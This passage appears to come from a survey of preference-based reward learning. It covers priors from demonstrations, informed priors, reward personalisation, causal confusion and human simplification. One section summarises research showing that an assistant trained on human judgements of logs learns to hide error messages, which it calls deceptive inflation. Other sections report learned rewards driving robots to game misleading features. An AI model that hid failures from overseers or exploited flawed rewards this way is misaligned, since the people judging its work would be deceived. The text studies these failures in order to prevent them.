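At even odds, the question about the coffee robot has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. Comparing two segments whose distances differ by 4 instead of 2 would raise this to 0.47 bits, because the teacher would make fewer mistakes. Comparing two segments at the same distance would have an expected gain of zero.

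The gain also depends on the prior, falling to 0.06 bits at odds of 9 to 1 and to 0.007 bits at 99 to 1, whichever value the odds favour. A confident prior saves questions if the confidence is justified. If it isn't, the program needs more correct answers to recover, and it ranks the questions that would supply those answers below others.

### A coarse prior from demonstrations

A prior can come from demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argued that a demonstration contains more information than a comparison but is less accurate, partly because people find it hard to steer a robot arm by remote control. Their method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards:

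1. A person demonstrates the task once or a few times.
2. The program gives each weight vector a probability proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the total reward of the demonstrations under those weights and β reflects how skilled the person is.
3. This distribution becomes the prior for the comparisons. The program picks each pair of segments to rule out as many of the remaining weight vectors as possible, whichever answer the teacher gives.

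The rule in step 2 is a simplification because it ignores what else the demonstrator could have done, which a full model would account for. If a feature has the same high total in every possible segment, a demonstration provides no information about its weight, but the rule raises the weight anyway.

The criterion in step 3, called volume removal, differs from information gain. With exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, no pair can score above 0.5 on volume removal, and a pair that shows the same segment twice reaches this maximum even though the answer would carry no information. Palan and colleagues give an approximation under which such a pair scores zero, a correction that information gain does not need.

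In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 questions gave weights as accurate as 20 questions alone for a Fetch robot arm reaching a goal, 30 for driving on a highway, and 35 for landing a spacecraft. Palan and colleagues describe runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 may be extrapolations.

In an early example of a misleading prior, three demonstrations gave worse results than one on the reaching task, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that demonstrations on this task were of lower quality, so using more of them concentrated the prior further from the true reward. This follows from the formula in step 2, where three demonstrations that share the same error triple the exponent.

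A variant keeps the demonstration as a third option and asks the teacher to rank all three. This variant helped most when the demonstration was poor. However, a ranking of three segments can carry up to 2.6 bits, so the number of rankings isn't comparable with the number of ordinary comparisons.

Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch robot, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot better at the task when it was trained with comparisons (p = 0.02), but did not find that method easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to compute. The study shows that comparisons can improve on demonstrations alone, but it doesn't measure how much the prior reduced the number of comparisons needed.

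### A starting point from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used earlier tasks instead of demonstrations to find starting weights for a neural network reward model, so that a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. They did not compute a distribution over the weights.

The technique is called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). For each earlier task, the program takes a training step from the starting weights on that task's comparisons and measures the loss after the step. It then changes the starting weights to lower this loss across all the tasks. Suppose there is one weight whose best value is 2 for one task and 4 for another, and a training step covers half the distance to the best value. The best starting point is 3, which leaves an error of 0.5 after one step on either task. Starting from 0 would leave errors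 of 1 and 2.

Whenever new labels arrive, the program resets the reward model to its starting weights and trains it on all the labels for the new task. A short training run keeps the weights close to their starting values, much as a Gaussian prior centred there would.

Hejna and Sadigh trained the starting weights on 10 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested them on six others. The agents reached success rates near 100% on almost all six with a twentieth of the labels used in the PEBBLE paper. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. The 20-fold reduction is relative to the largest number of labels in the PEBBLE paper, which may be more than PEBBLE needs. It also excludes the labels for the 10 training tasks, which a program computed from known rewards. Some Meta-World tasks had taken up to 50,000 labels. A twentieth of that is 2,500, which would take a person two to three and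 a half hours to provide.

The method also worked with human teachers on simpler tasks, but they found many of the questions hard to answer. The program chose pairs for which several reward models made conflicting predictions, and these pairs often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the teachers skip questions and added more random pairs. In a test on a real robot arm with synthetic labels, the arm or the block it pushed ended up 9 cm from the goal on average, compared with 17 cm for PEBBLE.

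The starting point learned from earlier tasks was a disadvantage when people taught the robot to close a door. Those tasks had favoured grasping the handle first, whereas PEBBLE made progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

### Sorting features by how well they were taught

DemPref's prior treats a demonstration as equally reliable for every feature, but people rarely demonstrate every feature equally well. Someone guiding a robot arm across a table might always keep the cup upright but ignore its distance to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call a neglected feature like distance to the laptop underspecified. They look for such features by comparing demonstrations, since a feature's total should vary less when the person controls it carefully.

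How much variation is normal depends on the feature, so the program needs a reference. It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and a list of features, and labels each feature as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The program simulates demonstrators who attend to some of the relevant features and ignore the rest, covering every possible combination.
3. From these simulations, it learns how much each feature varies over 10 demonstrations when the demonstrator attends to it and when the demonstrator ignores it.
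4. It compares the variation in the person's demonstrations with both patterns and selects the most probable set of underspecified features.

Suppose the amount of variation in the robot's distance from the laptop is four times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if the person attended to it. If the two were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the feature is underspecified is 80%.

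The language model is necessary because variation alone can't distinguish neglect from indifference. Someone who doesn't care about an apple on the table will also pass it at varying distances. The model is prompted to label a feature as relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and as irrelevant if in doubt. A feature that matters only to someone with unusual preferences is therefore likely to be labeled irrelevant.

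The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because low variation can make a feature look well taught when it wasn't. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, its distance from the robot may have hardly varied, although the demonstrations show little about how to treat it. A person who makes the same mistake every time also produces low variation.

In this first version, the robot names the underspecified feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot had named the feature, and slightly worsened it when the robot had given no guidance or had only shown its current behaviour. Much of the difference arose because, after the robot named a feature, the program relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting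 in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

### The informed prior

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the additional demonstrations with preference comparisons. They argue that asking for another demonstration again burdens someone who already struggled to convey the feature. The sorted features now determine the prior.

The program first computes a posterior from the demonstrations, as in DemPref, and draws a sample of weight vectors from it. It then fits a Gaussian to this sample, which is a bell curve in several dimensions with a mean for each weight and a matrix describing their spread and correlations. Finally, it edits the Gaussian separately for each group of features:

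- For well-taught features, it keeps the means, spreads and correlations within the group.
- For underspecified features, it sets the mean to zero and makes the distribution flat, so that the demonstrations no longer favour any value.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and keeps the distribution narrow.

It also removes all correlations between groups. Otherwise, a misleading estimate for one group could still influence the others.

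The width of the prior on an irrelevant feature depends on the language model. The program asks it about each feature 10 times and takes the majority answer. The precision, which is one divided by the variance, is then

precision = share of votes for "irrelevant" × median precision of the well-taught features

In the following example, the numbers after ± are standard deviations. The laptop is the only well-taught feature, and eight of the ten votes on the apple were for "irrelevant".

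| Weight on distance to | Group | Estimate from demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Person | Underspecified | −0.3 ± 0.1 | Flat |
| Apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The demonstrations suggest that the robot should approach the person, perhaps because the shortest path happened to lead past them. The informed prior discards this estimate of the reward weight for the person. The weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so if the laptop weight is 0.6 and the apple weight is zero, the weight for the person can range from −0.8 to +0.8.

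The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, a criterion Merker and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about that weight, so the program directs its questions at the person without needing a special rule.

Flattening the prior loses information when the discarded estimate was right. Going from 9 to 1 in favour of the truth to even odds loses about as much evidence as two correct answers provide. Flattening is therefore worthwhile only if estimates for neglected features are much less reliable than they appear from the demonstrations.

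### Telling the teacher what to look at

The program can also use the sorting to guide the teacher. In the study with human teachers, the robot's instructions named the underspecified feature and added, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The program then assumes that the teacher's answer depends only on that feature.

Suppose segment A stays 2 units further from the person than segment B but comes 2 units closer to the laptop. The true reward weights are 0.5 for distance from the person and 0.6 for distance from the laptop. A teacher who considers both features finds B slightly better, because 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, and picks A 45% of the time. A teacher who considers only the person picks A 73% of the time. If the laptop's weight is known and the person's weight is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, telling the teacher to consider only the person raises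 the expected information gain from 0.12 to 0.16 bits.

This works only if the teacher follows the instruction. A teacher who still considers both features picks B 55% of the time, and the program counts each of those answers as evidence that the robot should approach the person. Even if the teacher complies, the answers don't show how to balance distance from the person against distance from the laptop.

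### Results with simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior on two simulated tasks, carrying a coffee cup across a table and carrying a sharp utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features. There were 20 combinations of task and ignored features. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test segments that the learned reward ranked highest, relative to the range of possible rewards.

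The standard method uses the posterior from the demonstrations unedited. Averaged over all combinations, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than this method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions on the stove task, when the demonstrations were given without regard to the distance to the person or whether the utensil pointed at that person. These percentages compare rewards after the same number of questions, so they don't measure what share of the questions the prior saves.

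Two of the other comparisons help explain the gain. Concentrating the prior near zero for only the irrelevant features improved on the standard method but did less well than the full informed prior, so discarding the estimates for underspecified features also helped. Fitting the Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the benefit comes from the edits, which more than make up for the detail lost in fitting.

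Telling the simulated teacher what to look at had mixed effects. With two underspecified features, the informed prior did about equally well with and without the instruction. With one underspecified feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. As the program becomes more certain of the person's weight, that weight grows from zero. The limit on the length of the weight vector then forces the other weights to shrink, and the answers contain no information that could correct this. For example, if the person's weight reaches 0.8, the others can have a combined length of at most 0.6.

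Combining the instruction with the unedited prior was worse still. In all four settings, this combination levelled off below the standard method without the instruction. The demonstrations had given irrelevant features spurious weights, and answers about a single relevant feature never corrected them. Merker and colleagues suggest that later questions should direct attention to more features, but they haven't tested this.

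### Results with twelve people

Twelve people then answered comparisons for the coffee task. Each person answered 10 questions about a neglected laptop and 10 about a neglected person under all four combinations of prior (informed or unedited) and instruction (present or absent).

The informed prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward on their own, with no significant difference between them, and combining them worked best. After accounting for the other effects and consistent differences between people, the prior explained 92% of the remaining variation and the instruction explained 87%. These figures measure how consistent the effects were across participants, not how much better the robot would behave.

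Part of this consistency comes from the design. A simulated demonstrator supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants, who all started each task from the same ones. The program also received the correct sorting of the features instead of inferring it. The study therefore tests the informed prior and the instruction only when the sorting is correct, and on only two sets of demonstrations.

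The instruction helped people even with the unedited prior, unlike in the simulations. Without the instruction, the simulated teacher weighs all features exactly as the true reward does. People probably don't, so they have more to gain from knowing which features to focus on. Ten questions may also be too few for the instruction's disadvantages to appear.

Participants found the questions easier to answer with the instruction and rated their workload at about 17 on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 without it, but they didn't significantly prefer having it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

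Merker and colleagues also compared these ratings with those from the earlier study, in which different people guided the robot arm by hand. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons (4 against 32), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

In a final test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen after the program had learned a reward from 10 comparisons. When the demonstrations neglected the distance to a cat, the standard method moved the knife substantially closer to the cat than the informed prior did. The two methods behaved similarly when the demonstrations neglected the direction of the blade. Stored segments with different blade directions were common, so even the standard method had many useful pairs to show.

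### The cost of sorting a feature wrongly

The program sorts the features once, before the first question, and doesn't revise the result. How much an error costs depends on its direction.

If the program wrongly treats a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate. This happened in the simulations, for example with the height of the coffee cup above the table. The learned reward was initially worse than with the correct sorting, and it caught up only after the program had asked enough extra questions to replace the lost estimate.

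An underspecified feature that looks well taught keeps its misleading estimate, as in the 9-to-1 case at the start of this section. The unjustified confidence also makes the program less likely to generate queries about the feature.

The most serious error is to classify a feature as irrelevant when the teacher cares about it. The prior then holds the feature's weight near zero, almost as tightly as it holds the weights of well-taught features. Answers can still shift the weight slowly unless the instruction is used. In that case, the program treats the feature as having no effect on the teacher's choices, so no number of answers can change the estimate.

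### Priors learned from other people

People who use the same language model want different things from it, and few will answer hundreds of questions to teach it their taste. Two methods from 2025 learn a prior from other users. Both assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that everyone shares:

reward for user i = λ₁ × base₁ + λ₂ × base₂ + … + λ_J × base_J

The program learns the base rewards from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only their weights. With six base rewards, it fits six weights, whereas a separate linear reward over the 4,096 numbers that describe an answer would have 4,096.

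For example, suppose one base reward measures detail and another measures informality. Answer A scores 2 higher than answer B on detail and 1 lower on informality. For a user with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, so the model predicts an 82% chance that this user prefers A.

A prior over the weights of base rewards rules out every reward that isn't a combination of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. PReF then has the user compare the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain. With 15 of these comparisons, it reached the same accuracy as with more than 40 random ones. On one dataset, using more than six base rewards brought little further benefit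 when each user made 40 comparisons.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to teach the program and 15 to evaluate it. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base rewards worked for real people even though they came from simulated users. But the study had no control in which volunteers saw answers tailored to someone else, so some of the gain might come from changes that most people like.

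LoRe, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. A user who dislikes what a base reward measures can't give it a negative weight, so another base reward has to represent the opposite taste. The results below are each model's accuracy in predicting new users' choices.

| Dataset | Answers per new user | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
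| PersonalLLM (simulated users, most diverse setting) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries (100 labels per earlier user) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM (people from 75 countries) | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is surprising because four comparisons carry at most four bits of information about a person. Part of the gain may come from better base rewards rather than from accurate estimates of each user's weights. Giving every new user the same average weights would test this.

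Another group obtained less favourable results in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, a single reward for everyone, with no personalisation, predicted new users' choices with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for LoRe and 81.1% for PReF. PReF was 94.4% accurate for users whose labels had helped train the base rewards, which suggests that it had difficulty adapting to new users. The paper's own method came first with 95.1%, as LoRe had in the study that introduced it. The reference model in both studies scored 76.1% in one and 58.9% in the other, so their test conditions must have differed.

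## When the teacher judges by something the abstraction dropped

Most of the methods so far depend on a description of the task, such as a set of blocks, an encoding or a list of named features. If a teacher judges by something the description leaves out, the program still has to fit a reward to the teacher's answers using only what the description includes.

### Noise or false credit

Suppose a robot carries mugs past a laptop, and the teacher always prefers the segment that stays further from the laptop. The reward model receives the robot's speed but not the laptop's position. If speed is unrelated to distance from the laptop, the teacher picks the slower segment half the time. The labels are then random with respect to speed, so the best weight on speed is zero.

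Now suppose the slower segment is also the more distant one in 80% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when being slower adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to a segment's total reward. This reward predicts 80% of the answers correctly, although the teacher doesn't care about speed. More labels of the same kind only narrow the estimate around the wrong weight.

This is the causal confusion that spoiled two of Bewley and Lecue's reward trees. It can also occur when the reward model receives everything the teacher cares about along with other information.

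### Accurate rewards that train bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They took an expert policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded up to 324 episodes. A synthetic teacher compared every pair of episodes by true reward, which gave 52,326 labels for the largest dataset. The reward model received all the information needed to compute the true reward, plus irrelevant measurements such as joint angles.

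| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs (52,326 labels) | Success with 780 labels | Success with 52,326 labels | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than the expert policy on all three tasks, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. In most of the feeding episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance, so the robot could increase its reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. On the reaching task, high speed coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the arm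 learned to spin.

Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved results on the reaching task, so an abstraction that drops the right features can prevent causal confusion. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading measurement.

Dropping the wrong features was much worse. In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, and the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. On the recorded behaviour, the EPIC distance to the true reward rose from 0.165 to 0.684, equivalent to the correlation falling from 0.95 to 0.06.

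On the scratching task, performance improved greatly when the reward model received one extra feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch properly. The model could have computed this from its other inputs, but it never learned to. This supports the idea behind PRIOR's predicates, provided that someone chooses the right ones.

Two attempted fixes failed. Penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour made the results worse. Adding ten newly labelled episodes from the current policy in each of 50 rounds did not correct the reward. This is a reason not to rely on repeated labelling alone, although it helped in experiments by Christiano and colleagues and by Bewley and Lecue.

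In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the teacher adds a short reason in plain language to each comparison. The method, ReCouPLe, trains the encoding of a segment to align with the encoding of the reason, and the paper reports significantly less causal confusion than with existing methods. But if the teacher's reason is about the laptop and the reward model's input doesn't include the laptop, the reason can at most show that the input is missing something.

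### Recordings without failures

A reward model can also miss a feature because its training data never includes failures involving that feature. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three general-purpose reward models that score videos of robots against a written instruction, and compared their rankings with those of people who had watched the same real robots. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but 52% to 62% when it was tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

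In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successes. One model learns to give frame t of a successful T-frame video a reward of t / T, so it mainly learns to recognize progress. Its only bad examples are altered copies of successful videos, which don't show realistic collisions.

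Tian and colleagues therefore want laboratories to collect and release recordings of failures. When they showed one of the models videos of real failures before it scored new ones, its rankings moved closer to people's. These models don't learn from human comparisons, but a preference learner has the same difficulty. If no stored segment goes near the laptop, no comparison can show that the teacher cares about it.

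### How optimisation breaks the correlation

In recordings of mixed quality, good traits tend to occur together. A skilled robot is faster than a clumsy one and bumps into fewer things, so a reward for speed alone ranks most segments correctly. But a robot that is already as skilled as it can be may have to take less care to go faster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this situation under four assumptions:

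1. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources.
3. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
4. The robot raises this reward as far as it can.

For example, let x be a robot's speed and y its distance from the laptop. Neither can be negative, and x² + y² can't exceed 100. The teacher values x + y, but the learned reward includes only x.

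| Speed (learned reward) | Greatest possible distance | Value to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Optimisation helps the teacher at first but eventually leaves them worse off than at the start. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The loss in the example is limited because distance can't fall below zero. They also prove that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if large enough changes in any direction make the world impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns from each attribute would meet the second condition.

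The argument depends on the attributes competing with each other. On the grid with its goal in the corner, the nine blocks dropped 42% of the reward's variation without harming behaviour, because reaching the goal didn't require sacrificing anything they had dropped.

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is to keep updating the reward. At a speed of 2, one more unit of speed reduces distance by about 0.2 units, but at a speed of 9 it reduces distance by about 2. A person who notices this can switch the reward from speed to distance at the right time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates. A third remedy is to limit how hard the robot optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*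 (2026) includes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss this.

New preference labels provide updates of this kind. In the example, they could reduce the weight on speed once the robot passes too close to the laptop, but they couldn't teach the robot to stay away, because the learned reward doesn't include distance from the laptop.

### People simplify too

People don't keep every detail in mind either. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose what to include in their picture of a task according to

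value of a simplified picture = value of the resulting plan in the real task − number of causes and effects included

If each move and each obstacle considered carries a penalty of 1, an obstacle is worth considering when ignoring it would add three moves to the route, but not when it wouldn't affect the route.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles. Afterwards, they reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth considering according to the formula. In another experiment, 78 people saw mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. They then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The formula helped explain their memory more than any of ten alternatives did, including other theories of planning and simple visual cues.

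The obstacles worth considering depend on the start and the goal, which changed with every maze, so a fixed set of blocks can't match how people simplify across tasks. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people even add objects to their mental picture while they imagine what happens next. However, Ho's participants planned their own routes, and a teacher who judges a robot's behaviour may simplify differently.

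Whether a program should copy the teacher's simplification depends on why the teacher simplifies. Someone may ignore a shelf because the robot can't reach it, in which case dropping the shelf from the reward model's input saves labels. But if they ignore a cable on the floor because they haven't noticed it, dropping the cable makes the oversight permanent. Comparisons alone don't distinguish these cases, so keeping the cable in the reward model's input and including the simplification in the program's model of the teacher is safer, as with the grid teacher who notices only walls.

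### Judging by where a segment leads

The Bradley–Terry model as used so far assumes that people compare the total rewards of two segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, or how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = best return from the start − (rewards in the segment + best return from the end)

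Suppose an agent is five moves from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In segment A, it takes two steps toward the goal, and in segment B, it takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the usual model predicts a tie. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for A and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for B. If the model uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts a 98% probability that the teacher prefers A.

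Judging by regret also avoids the constant-offset problem. If adding a constant to every reward changes which behaviour is best, it also changes the regrets, so the teacher's answers can be used to tell the two reward functions apart. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret are always enough to identify the best policies, while comparisons by total reward sometimes aren't.

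They then taught people a delivery game on a 10×10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The cross-entropy loss on new preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model fits better, but both models' losses are closer to the loss from guessing than to zero. This is partly because people could call two segments equal, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

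With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour more often than the total-reward model did. With 181 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, and without them it led to behaviour worse than random.

Matching how people judge therefore seems to help, at least on this task, but it also carries their mistakes about the future into the learned reward. A teacher who wrongly believes that the robot can fit through a gap will prefer segments in which the robot heads for it, and a regret model will treat those preferences as evidence about the reward.

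Ignoring how people judge can also lead to errors. Suppose a teacher prefers segments in which a robot grasps a door handle, because that leads to an open door. A model that explains preferences by total reward may then assign reward to the grasp itself. If holding the handle earns 0.1 per step, and opening the door earns 10 but is followed by 200 steps without reward, the robot earns more by holding the handle forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a similar example that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can lead to severely misaligned behaviour.

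If a teacher judges by regret, the abstraction also has to keep more of the state than the reward depends on. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding toward a wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Until the crash, the first car has the higher total reward, but they expect people to prefer the second. If the reward depends only on contact with the wall, an abstraction can drop the car's speed and direction and still represent every reward exactly. But without the speed and direction, the program can't predict which car is about to crash, so it can't compute the regret.

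### When the teacher sees only part of the state

Teachers can also miss a feature because nobody shows it to them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a person judges a software assistant by a log of its work. The assistant can install a program normally, install it with error messages hidden, or not try to install it.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and not trying is worth 0. A blank log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or didn't try. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid a failure, they value a blank log at −0.6. Hiding the error lowers the true value by 1 but raises the apparent value by 4.4, so the assistant learns from the preference labels to hide errors.

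Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by making the teacher overestimate it. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy accepts a worse result so that the teacher underestimates it less. An assistant might fill the log with details the person doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs if what the teacher sees depends only on the state, the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best.

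The program needs a model of what the teacher believes after seeing each log. A reward model whose input is limited to what the teacher sees learns how good the behaviour looks, and giving it the full state doesn't solve the problem because the labels still depend on what the teacher saw.

Even a perfect model of those beliefs may not be enough to identify the right reward. Suppose that after reading a log of a successful installation, the person believes there is a 90% chance error messages were on and a 10% chance they were off. A reward of 5 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 4 with messages on and 14 with messages off, because 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. Both rewards predict the same answers, but the second trains the assistant to turn the messages off.

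In four small simulated cases, the standard method never learned the best policy. A method given the teacher's beliefs learned it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to show the teacher more, for example by combining a few full inspections, which take more effort, with many easier partial ones.

### What synthetic teachers can't test

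A synthetic teacher scores the full state with a fixed reward function, so an abstraction passes the test if it keeps the features in that function, whatever else it drops. On a benchmark where the true reward is mostly running speed, an abstraction can drop the laptop and still pass. Passing shows that the abstraction fits the reward an engineer wrote for the benchmark, but it is little evidence of whether the abstraction keeps what a person would notice.

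All six teachers in B-Pref start from the true rewards of the steps shown. Five of them then depart from perfect answers in ways that people probably do too, but none overlooks a feature or considers where a segment leads. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, none would reliably prefer walking toward the goal to walking away from it.

Synthetic teachers also tend to share the assumptions of the method under test. In simulations on 100 random delivery tasks, Knox and colleagues had each preference model learn from labels it had generated. This shows how well each model works if its assumption is true, but they needed the 50 people to find out which assumption was closer to the truth.

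Lang and colleagues programmed a teacher with a blind spot, and Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who neglects a feature. Such simulations can test whether a method works despite a known mismatch, but researchers still need to study people to find out which mismatches occur in practice.

### Checks for a bad abstraction

If prediction error stays high as the number of labels grows, the abstraction may have dropped something the teacher judges by. Random mistakes by the teacher also keep the error high, but asking some questions twice can tell the two apart. A teacher who makes random mistakes 10% of the time gives the same answer twice in 82% of cases, and no model can predict more than 90% of those answers. If the teacher repeats 98% of answers, the mistake rate is only about 1%. A reward model stuck at 75% accuracy is then probably missing something the teacher uses, though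 its assumption about how people judge could also be wrong. The repeats should come much later and with the two segments swapped, so that neither memory nor a habit of choosing the left one inflates the agreement.

A low prediction error doesn't show that the abstraction kept what the teacher judges by. Tien and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted more than 92% of new answers, but the policies trained on them still failed. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. The new pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the old ones, so the misleading correlations still held. A better test is to show the teacher a segment from the newly trained policy next to a good stored segment. The learned reward gave the failing policy the higher score in all three of their main tasks, and a person watching the robot arm spin would probably have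 disagreed at once.

The program can also show the teacher pairs of segments with identical abstract states. Suppose it shows ten such pairs, and in each pair one segment stays further from the laptop. If the laptop doesn't matter, each answer is a coin flip, and the chance that nine or more answers favour the same side is about 2%. Ten questions can therefore show that the abstraction is wrong, but they are too few to measure how much the laptop matters. With 20 candidate features, at least one false alarm is fairly likely, so any feature flagged by the test needs to be tested again on new pairs. The test also misses features that the teacher can't see, because the teacher can only guess on those pairs.

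If nobody knows which feature to suspect, the program can show the teacher three segments from the same block, two at a time, and check whether the answers form a consistent order. Random answers form one 75% of the time, so one consistent triple is weak evidence, but ten in a row would occur by chance 6% of the time.

Once the teacher ranks a block's members consistently, the program can split the block by the detailed feature that best predicts the ranking, much as a reward tree chooses its splits. This can repeat the original mistake if two features are correlated. If slower segments in the block also stay further from the laptop, the program may split by speed when the teacher is judging by distance. Before accepting the split, it should ask the teacher to compare pairs in which the slower segment passes closer to the laptop. If the stored behaviour contains no such pairs, the robot has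 to record some first.
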